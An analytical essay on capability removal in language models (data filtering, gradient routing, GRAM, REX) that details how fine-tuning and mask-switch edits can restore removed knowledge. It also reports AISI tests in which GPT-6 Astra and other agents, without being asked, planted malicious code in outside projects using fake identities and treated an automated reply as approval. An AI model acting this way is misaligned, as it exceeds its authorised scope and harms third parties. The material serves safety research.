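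Developers say little about how they filter. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). O'Brien and colleagues list several developers that mention filtering, but none explains precisely what it removed or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that companies keep these details private because of competition and copyright concerns.

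The makers of specialised biological models have been more open. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Such exclusions are easier to define than "dangerous text", because biological databases record which organism a sequence comes from.

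### Teaching the missing material later

Anyone who has the weights can try to train the model on what the developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers on the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences tested withstood.

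The filtered models also passed a test that most of the unlearned models in *Erase or Hide?* had failed. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text, their scores on hazardous biology did not rise. The same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when the target subject comes up. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not merely suppressed.

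Resistance to retraining is still limited. Three hundred million tokens are about 0.05% of each model's training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker has suitable data.

The data may be the harder part to obtain. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless collection. An attacker needs only a few examples to undo a model's refusals, but has to find the missing information before teaching it to a filtered model.

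Leaving dangerous material out of training gives little protection if the data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to three billion weights and left out viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more as the models grew, but fine-tuning on the missing protein families restored it. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker would not have had to discover them.

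Some results on text are also less encouraging than *Deep Ignorance*. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports that a filtered model with one billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is probably due to the measure. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it has to know specific facts to answer questions about them.

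Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to strengthen filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and the model's performance on other text hardly suffered. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. However, two million tokens is still only about twenty long books.

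### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the hazardous topics. A language model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. In the "closed-book" version, the model under test saw only the question, while in the "open-book" version it also saw a passage containing the answer.

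The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They lacked the facts but could still read a technical passage and use it. A model connected to a search engine can find such passages itself, so filtering protects much less against information that is easy to look up. It protects better against facts that are scattered or obscure.

Circuit breaking helped filtered models resist answering even when they were given the passage. The two methods complement each other, since filtering withstands fine-tuning better than circuit breaking does but is weaker against supplied facts. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage.

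A model may also work out missing facts from the material that remains in its training data. In the larger protein models, filtering did more harm to predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's fitness than to predictions of how they affect its stability. Maiwald and colleagues think knowledge of other proteins carries over better to some tasks than to others. Stability depends on physical principles that apply to all proteins, so a model can presumably learn much about it without training on viral ones.

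This kind of inference may improve as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective for larger models, but they warn that this trend could reverse in much larger ones, which might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in the prompt. Their largest model and those in *Deep Ignorance* are far too small to test this.

### Missing facts and missing skills

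O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for specialist knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. Propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, differ in their view because they require no precise knowledge. They examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

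Hacking fits neither description well. It uses some specialist facts, such as the details of known flaws and published ways to exploit them, and a filter could remove many of these. But much of the rest is ordinary programming. A person looking for a flaw has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, and write and debug a program that triggers the fault. A model trained without any text that teaches these skills could not program. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

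None of the filtering experiments described here tried to remove hacking ability, but OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra provide a little evidence about whether filtering would work. Astra exploited some browser flaws so recent that it had probably not read about most of them in training. It must therefore have applied a general skill to new cases. Removing older write-ups of exploits from the training data might have weakened that skill, but the tests don't show how much.

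Biology has the same division between facts and skills. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may require other advanced abilities, such as using tools and interpreting images. A filtered model that failed every WMDP question might still help someone find out why an experiment went wrong, because it would have learned how from thousands of harmless laboratory papers.

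## Can a capability be confined to parts that are then removed?

Data filtering leaves all users with a model that lacks knowledge of a subject, including vaccine researchers who may need it, and the model still learns from any hazardous documents the filter misses. A developer could instead let the model learn the subject but confine the knowledge to a removable module, a set of parameters (weights) trained to hold one capability. The developer could then publish a safer model without the module and give vetted users the complete one.

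Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across the whole network. To confine that knowledge to removable parts, the developer has to control where it goes during training or move it afterwards, and researchers have tried both.

### Directing knowledge to chosen parameters

A network learns from each batch of text in two passes. In the forward pass, it predicts the text. In the backward pass, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. This quantity, called the gradient, determines how the weight changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed leaving the forward pass alone and controlling the backward pass. Their rule is

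g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the error signal that reaches part v of the network, ∂u/∂v measures how strongly v affects a later part u, and the sum covers every part that v feeds into directly. In ordinary training, every α equals 1. In gradient routing, the developer sets α separately for each piece of training text, and a value of 0 blocks the signal. For text about viruses, the developer can block the signal everywhere except in the module. The whole network still helps predict the text, but the module does most of the learning.

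Cloud and colleagues added spare units to a small model with 28 million weights and trained it on children's stories. They routed words from stories that mentioned forests or trees to the spare units, then deleted these units after training. They repaired some of the damage with a few more training steps on other stories. They then retrained the model on 64 forest stories to measure how much of the removed capability returned.

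When every forest story was labeled, a model trained on filtered data resisted this retraining best. Once the researchers accounted for the general harm from gradient routing, routing was only about as robust as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations. A developer who has complete labels and wants only the safer model would therefore do better to filter the data.

Cloud and colleagues ran a test closer to the real problem on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "influenza", to a small part of the first eight layers. Deleting that part at first raised the model's error by 1.94 on general web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers. After some repair on general text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above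 it on general text. The removal therefore had a lasting effect specific to biology, though retraining on two papers is a very mild attack.

### Why unlabelled text tends to collect there too

The main argument for gradient routing is that labels are never complete. Cloud and colleagues repeated the forest experiment but labeled only some of the forest stories and treated the rest as ordinary text. Gradient routing then removed the topic better than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

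The presumed reason is called absorption. Training on labelled text gives the module features that are useful for a wider subject than the labels cover. The module also runs when the model processes unlabelled text on that subject, so it already predicts some of that text correctly. This leaves less error for training to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

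In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one of the many numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. Similarly, in the virology test, the error on biology papers stayed 0.17 above its original level even when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the calculation.

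Absorption can happen only if the module is running when the model processes unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, an older design that sends each text through one of several separate modules. DEMix sent unlabelled forest stories through the module for ordinary stories, so that module learned about forests. Deleting the forest module was therefore useful only if every forest story had a label.

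In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published more direct evidence from Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), a stricter version of gradient routing. The original method blocks the error signal as it passes through the network, which disturbs learning in earlier layers and still lets some of the target text change shared parameters. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and then sets the unwanted ones to zero. It also switches off the dedicated parameters during training on some of the other text, so that the model learns to work without them.

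| Training text | Dedicated parameters in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | On | Dedicated only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | Shared only |
| Everything else | On | Both |

Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. To measure leakage, they asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to become as good at Spanish as the SGTM model was after removal. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The SGTM model ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

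965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

Under this definition, filtering always has 100% leakage, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from whatever the filter misses. SGTM's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. In the largest model, it stayed at or below 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish had no label.

To find out where unlabelled text has its effect, Shilov and colleagues turned off all the masks in a trained model and measured the gradients. Relative to their size, the dedicated parameters received much stronger updates from Spanish text than from English. The shared parameters received updates of similar strength from both languages, which fits the theory less well. They suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

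Spanish is also a favourable case because it shares few words with English, so a network can easily tell the two apart. Text about dangerous biology uses mostly the same words as text about medicine.

### Relearning biology after removal

Shilov and colleagues used a more realistic mixture in their largest experiment. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. In each layer, they dedicated to biology one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units that do much of the remaining computation.

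They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
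| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). To recover fully, the SGTM model had to be retrained on about two-thirds of that amount, which suggests that little of the knowledge had stayed in the remaining weights. The RMU model needed only about a tenth of the original amount.

SGTM's resistance might come partly from the model being slightly worse overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, so that those models were no better than the SGTM model at general text. In this comparison, SGTM did no better than the weak filter in the later stages of retraining, so it is safer to conclude that SGTM matches filtering than that it outperforms it.

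SGTM's advantage is that it removes knowledge more selectively. Shilov and colleagues expressed each model's performance as the share of an ordinary model's training computation that would have produced the same result. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the SGTM model performed like an ordinary model trained with 62% of the computation, compared with 33% for the strict filter. The weak filter reached 93% but left a little more biology knowledge in the model. On general subjects, SGTM's loss was equivalent to about 5% of the computation.

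A developer may also want to offer the complete model to trusted users, but in the main experiment the SGTM model was poor at biology even before the researchers removed anything, at 15% of the ordinary model's computation. The dedicated parameters were probably too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged them and let biology text update some shared parameters, the complete model rose to 70%. However, the removal was then less thorough, leaving 12%, compared with 5% or less for the filters.

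### Several removable subjects in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for offering different abilities to different users. Most of them work at AE Studio, whose research was the basis of Anthropic's post about an off switch for dual-use knowledge. Their method, published in July 2026, is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds several small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject, beside a large core that always runs. The output of a layer is

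h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), for i = 1 to N,

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1. If only the virology module is on, the layer adds the output of that module to the output of the core and ignores the others. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

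When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch, and the core learns from only some. When the model trains on general text, the core learns, and a randomly chosen module occasionally runs too, so that the core works well with or without modules.

Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

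The loss is the error in predicting text, and the baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. L, the baseline's learning curve, gives its loss after each training step, so L⁻¹ converts a loss into a number of steps. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. The ratio should be near 1 for subjects the model is supposed to keep and low for those it should lack.

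The ratio stays above zero even for a model that knows nothing about a subject. In a test on children's stories, models trained on data with a topic filtered out still scored 0.78 on that topic, because predicting a story depends mostly on knowing ordinary English. GRAM scored 0.77 on the topics it removed. After some retraining on those topics, the filtered models rose to 0.87 and GRAM to 0.86. An unlearning method called MaxEnt rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so it had hidden the topics more than removed them.

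The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM performed almost as well as the baseline on general text, and it kept and removed subjects about as well as filtering did. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of abilities, while GRAM needed one.

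Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the removed subjects by retraining on about 0.5 million tokens of each. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and much better than MaxEnt. But that is only 1.3% of the text the baseline was trained on for each subject, and Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens to restore biology to their model. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited adversary, and that someone with much more data should expect some recovery even from a filtered model.

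The small retraining budget also affects the results on scale. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data with the size of the model. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and both methods removed subjects more thoroughly in larger models. Larger models were also harder to retrain under both methods, but the retraining budget was the same for every size. It was about a fifth of the text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest, so the test became easier to withstand. Roland and colleagues ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model was better than expected at the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

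Roland and colleagues' strongest evidence for gradient routing comes from tests with incomplete labels. In models with 400 million weights, they hid half of the labels and let every module run and learn on the unlabelled text. GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse, scoring 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology papers in the general text, so the model learns from them as usual. Roland and colleagues think GRAM's virology module probably absorbed much of the content of those papers, but they have not tested this directly.

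A simpler method also did well in the main experiment. It trains one model on filtered data, then trains a separate small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each sensitive subject. Adapters matched GRAM when the labels were complete and only one subject was on. They did worse when several subjects were on at once, and were no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Adapters may be enough for a developer who has good labels and wants to offer one subject at a time.

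### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM work only if the developer chooses the sensitive subjects before training begins. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished models. Their method, REX ("Relocating into Removable EXperts"), applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token. Two of the three models studied, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, have 256 selectable experts in each layer and use eight at a time. The third, Gemma 4, has 128.

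Jin and colleagues first recorded which experts the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text. In each layer, they copied the eight experts with the largest difference, added the copies as new "target" experts, and weakened the originals. They then trained the router to send hazardous text to the target experts and general text elsewhere. Training on hazardous text could not change the original experts, which had to learn to handle general text without the target experts. They hoped that the hazardous knowledge in the original experts would fade because nothing reinforced it.

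Finally, they excised (deleted) the target experts from the model. Some hazardous knowledge remained in the other experts and in shared parts that REX had not changed, so they then ran a short round of RMU. The table gives scores on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original | Excision only | RMU only | Excision and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
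| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |

The effect of excision depended on which experts were deleted. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, its score stayed at about 79%. But excision alone removed only about a third of the advantage over guessing in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, and about a sixth in Gemma 4. Most of the fall in the final scores came from RMU, which is easy to reverse.

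Putting the target experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues rightly conclude that the knowledge is stored in these experts, but the model without them had scored 62.9% before the RMU cleanup, so much of the same knowledge must also have been stored elsewhere. This is less surprising given that, according to the training settings, the target experts did not learn at all in four of the six tests, including biology on Qwen3.5. They therefore remained near-copies of experts that stayed in the model.

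The process also removed a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and from 81.7% to 79.0% on all other subjects.

### How much of the removal lasts

Developers usually fine-tune a model before release, and this can undo unlearning. Jin and colleagues therefore gave each model the same fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had left out the life-science material. They measured how much of the removal lasted with a "kept share":

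kept share = (W_B − W_250M) ÷ (W_B − W₀).

W_B is the original model's WMDP score, W₀ is the score after removal, and W_250M is the score after fine-tuning. For biology on Qwen3.5, REX's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, so its kept share was

(83.2 − 42.8) ÷ (83.2 − 32.4) = 40.4 ÷ 50.8 ≈ 80%.

A separately tuned RMU baseline rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, so its kept share was about 13%. REX did less well on Intern-S2, where it rose from 29.6% to 55.0% and its kept share was only about 53%.

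The kept share does not measure how much a method originally removed. NPO, another unlearning method, lowered Qwen3.5's score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and after fine-tuning the score was 76.0%. Its kept share is therefore 106%, the best of the three, although the model still scored nearly as high as before unlearning.

A more important difference between REX and its rivals is that Jin and colleagues put the target experts back before fine-tuning REX and excised them again afterwards. During fine-tuning, the router could send any text related to the hazardous subject to the target experts, and whatever they learned was then removed with them. The models made with the other methods had no parts to remove, so they were fine-tuned directly. This is a fair test for a developer who fine-tunes a model before publishing it. It does not show what happens when someone downloads the excised model and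 fine-tunes it, because that person doesn't have the target experts.

One of the paper's ablations, which test parts of the method separately, is much closer to that case. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the same way after excision and RMU, without putting the experts back. The table shows the biology scores after fine-tuning, with the kept share in brackets.

| Model | RMU baseline | REX, excised after fine-tuning | REX, excised before fine-tuning |
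|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 78.3 (13%) | 42.8 (80%) | 63.0 (40%) |
| Intern-S2 | 82.0 (3%) | 55.0 (53%) | 64.6 (35%) |
| Gemma 4 | 60.8 (36%) | 41.3 (83%) | 55.7 (51%) |

REX still did better than RMU, but its advantage was much smaller. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in the last column nearly match those after excision but before the RMU cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup and left only the effect of excision. Gemma 4 recovered less, and it is unclear why.

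The fine-tuning data almost certainly didn't teach the models this biology, because it left out the life sciences and the same fine-tuning changed the original models' scores by about one point at most. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the excised models. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on unrelated text, hazardous knowledge did not come back.

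Removal lasted better in cybersecurity, where the models that Jin and colleagues excised before fine-tuning ended at about 36% on WMDP's questions, while the original models had scored between 51% and 59%. But none of these runs simulates a determined attacker, who would fine-tune the excised model on hazardous papers instead of general instructions. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM against that kind of attack, but Jin and colleagues did not report such a test for REX.

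### Switching a module off or deleting it

A developer can disable a module by masking, which switches it off but keeps its parameters, or by excision, which deletes the parameters from the delivered copy. The two methods can produce the same answers. When Jin and colleagues compared them on the cybersecurity versions of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the WMDP scores differed by less than half a point.

They differ greatly in what a person who holds the file can do. In GRAM, a module's switch can also be set between 0 and 1. When Roland and colleagues raised it gradually from 0 to 1, the removed ability returned to the level of the ordinary model without any training. Anyone who obtained a masked GRAM model and could edit the program that runs it could restore the ability by changing only that setting. Masking therefore does not protect a model whose weights are released or stolen.

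For a hosted model, masking has an advantage over refusal training because the developer's software turns modules on and off, and nothing a user types can change that setting. A jailbreak can still draw out any knowledge in the core, but it cannot reach the knowledge in a module that is off. The developer can also turn a module on for a hospital and leave it off for everyone else, without storing a separate model for each.

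Excision protects the delivered copy even from someone who controls the computer it runs on. SGTM's removal is a form of excision, because it sets the dedicated parameters to zero, which leaves no knowledge in them. A masked module is like a de-armed fuze, and an excised one is closer to a sterilized fuze.

If the developer also serves the complete model to trusted users, however, it must keep the removed module. REX's target experts make up only about 3% of the experts in each layer of Qwen3.5, and putting them back into the published model restored nearly the full biology score. An attacker who already had the public model would need to steal only those experts, not the complete model. The developer has to guard them as carefully as the full weights, or destroy them and give up the complete version.

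### What stays in the shared parameters

All three methods leave most of the network shared, and some knowledge of the target subject gets into the shared part. GRAM allows this deliberately because it improves performance on what the model keeps. In the 800-million-weight experiment, each batch on a sensitive subject had a 50% chance of updating the core as well as the module. When Roland and colleagues raised this chance from 0 to 1 in tests on children's stories, the compute ratio improved from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics the model was meant to keep. But the ratio on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so no setting was best for both keeping and removing topics. In REX, the shared attention components stayed fixed while the knowledge was supposed to move, so they kept any of it they already held.

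Better routing may reduce this leakage, but it cannot separate skills that overlap, such as hacking and ordinary programming. Cloud and colleagues hope that gradient routing can improve the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they do not claim that it can avoid the trade-off. Roland and colleagues also accept that clean separation may be impossible when skills overlap.

Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be weak against facts supplied in the prompt, and they recommend using SGTM as one of several layers of defence.

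The evidence also comes mostly from small models. The largest SGTM model has 254 million weights and the largest GRAM model has 5 billion, both far fewer than the leading systems. Jin and colleagues used much larger models for REX, but the knowledge was already spread through them. Nobody has yet shown that a large model trained with gradient routing from the start keeps its separation through fine-tuning. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question about GRAM.

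The measurements have the same weaknesses as those in the filtering experiments. The researchers judged SGTM and GRAM on how well the models predict text, and REX mainly on multiple-choice questions, and neither kind of test involves a long practical task. Shilov and colleagues did check that the higher error on biology was spread over many words and did not come from a few extreme failures.

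## Where does the comparison between fuzes and models fail?

Deleting a module from a model resembles fuze safety more closely than training the model to refuse does. But fuze engineers wrote their rules to prevent accidents with devices that armies use one at a time and eventually want to explode. Language models differ on all three points, and some of these differences weaken the comparison more than others.

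### Credible environments and deliberate attacks

Fuze engineers start from a list of the conditions the device will go through. Fowler used the term "credible environment" for any environment the device may meet during its life cycle, such as extremes of temperature and humidity, electromagnetic effects, and reasonably expected combinations of these. Each weapon has its own list, and the list for one weapon seldom covers everything on the list for another, so a fuze moved to a new weapon needs further testing. *MIL-STD-1316E* adds an analysis of abnormal environments and of what personnel might do before the munition reaches safe separation.

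Fowler's scenarios covered accidents and combat, so the criteria account for careless handling and battle damage, but they are not written with someone in mind who studies the locks in order to defeat them. People constantly try to defeat the safeguards of publicly available models in this way, and they can try again after each failure.

If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

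1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table gives the result when *p* is one in a million.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |

The fuze standard's limit of one in a million applies to each fuze and covers everything that happens to it before the arming sequence begins, even if it is knocked a thousand times in storage. A limit of one in a million *per attempt* would be much weaker. To keep the total risk at one in a million over a million attempts, a safeguard could fail only about once in a trillion attempts. There is no evidence that any safeguard on a language model is nearly that reliable. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to defeat its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, although a hosted model has other layers of protection behind its refusals.

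Real attempts on a model are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Repeating a failed prompt a million times may gain almost nothing, because the model may reject it for the same reason every time. But an attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal learns from the failures, so the chance of success can rise. This doesn't happen with a fuze, where a knock that fails to open a lock does not improve the aim of the next knock.

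The best reply is that a fuze doesn't stop a skilled person with tools either. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires features that help disposal crews make a fuze safe with their own tools and procedures. For safety features operated by hand, the standard calls for the designer to minimise "inadvertent or unintended operation", which doesn't cover deliberate operation. Guards and locked magazines protect a shell from a saboteur. By the same reasoning, a model's refusals need only prevent accidental harm, while control over accounts and servers deals with deliberate misuse.

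This reply works fairly well for a model that only vetted partners can use, but less well for a public one, because strangers are invited to use it, while armies keep strangers away from their shells. By Fowler's definition, a person trying to get around a chatbot's refusals is a credible environment for that chatbot, since someone is certain to try. Publishing the weights would create a new application with a longer list of credible environments, including retraining, and a fuze engineer would not assume that tests on the developer's server still applied.

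### Harm that nobody requested

Current models do not look safe even when the comparison is limited to accidents. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in September 2026, reports a test of whether a model would cause harm that nobody had asked for. Before Astra's public release, AISI asked it to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra touched no real systems. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened.

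Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI gave it fewer tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra typically picked an outside software project and used fake identities to submit harmful code for review. The targets were out of scope, and nobody had told the model to attack them.

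Clearer instructions reduced the behaviour considerably but did not end it. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger it and stated more clearly that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Neither percentage describes Astra's behaviour in general, because AISI had chosen the worst scenarios.

Astra often asked for permission first, but the only answer it could get was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the message. Fowler warned fuze designers against the similar mistake of treating a voltage that can easily arise at other times as a sign of the decision to launch. An automatic reply is equally poor evidence that a person has authorised an attack.

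The 29.2% figure is not directly comparable to the fuze limit of one in a million, because the fuze limit applies to the complete safety system and AISI had deliberately removed one layer of Astra's. The test is more like disabling one lock of a fuze to see whether the others hold. It shows that Astra's training could not be relied on to prevent these attacks by itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. The main limitation AISI gave was that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

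In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be correct. AISI drew on earlier incidents, so it may have tested situations that OpenAI's tests covered less well. AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, and a more capable model will probably complete more of the attacks it begins. Neither explanation is established, and AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

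AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which seven models had access to the open internet and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. In ten runs, an agent (a model working on its own over many steps) took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public project and invented people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

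The institute acknowledges that it bears some of the responsibility. It had not told the agents to avoid such actions, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to the agent to have no solution within its scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The July runs also undermine the division between accidents and attacks. Nobody at AISI wanted to harm an outside project, so for the institute this was an accident. But the agent kept looking for another route when one failed, as a human attacker would. Heat, static electricity and falls can defeat a fuze, but they don't search for a weakness. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

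AISI concluded from the incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Fuze engineers reason similarly on this point. They assume that the detonator will fire, so they put a barrier in front of it.

### One munition and many copies

A fuze that arms by accident endangers the people near one munition. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can have wider effects, because the person who does it can publish the altered file, and anyone who downloads it can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

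Suppose a million people each hold a copy of a model, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to unlock it. If none of them could share the result, the expected number of unlocked copies would be one, just as a million fuzes at the limit would produce one failure on average. Now suppose that the first person to succeed publishes the unlocked version and everyone else takes it. There is a 63.2% chance that somebody succeeds, so the expected number becomes

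0.632 × 1,000,000 = 632,000.

The chance per person is the same in both cases. A low average failure rate keeps the number of fuze accidents low, but for published weights the average matters much less than whether the most capable person who tries succeeds and shares the result.

Fuzes can also fail together, because all fuzes of one type share a design and any fault in it. Copying can also help defenders, since one repair to a hosted model reaches all its users, whereas an army would have to recall its stockpile to fix a faulty fuze. But this advantage disappears once the weights are public, which is when copying does the most damage.

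A stronger reply is that copying a file multiplies an ability without multiplying the harm done with it. Once a warhead's fuze fires, no one has to do anything more for it to cause harm. When a model explains something dangerous, a person still has to act on the explanation, and in biology that also takes materials and a laboratory. Many of the 632,000 holders would do nothing harmful with their copies. The reply is weaker for hacking, because an agent with an internet connection can carry out much of an attack itself.

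### Who needs the charge?

A barrier that never opened would make the munition safe but useless. The main charge has to be present at full strength because someone intends to detonate it.

Most people who use a language model do not intend to use its most dangerous abilities. Someone who wants help with a tax return or a school biology project loses nothing if the model cannot help design a pathogen. For these users, a munition delivered without its charge is a closer parallel than a fuze with a barrier. Data filtering and excision both aim at something like this. Where they succeed, they also remove the hazard that remains in an unarmed munition, because a thief cannot extract a capability that the weights do not contain.

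Excessive caution also has different consequences for fuzes and models. Fuze engineers have to balance safety against reliability, because soldiers may depend on the weapon working. Most chatbot users don't need any weapons expertise from the model. A developer serving only those users would have reason to keep the ability and guard it only if removing it were expensive or damaged related useful knowledge.

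The objection therefore depends on the subject and the user. A vaccine laboratory may need detailed virology. Many more people have a legitimate need in cybersecurity, because finding flaws is an ordinary part of writing software. The fuze comparison is still reasonable for these users, because they want the ability to be present while everyone else wants it held back until the right conditions occur.

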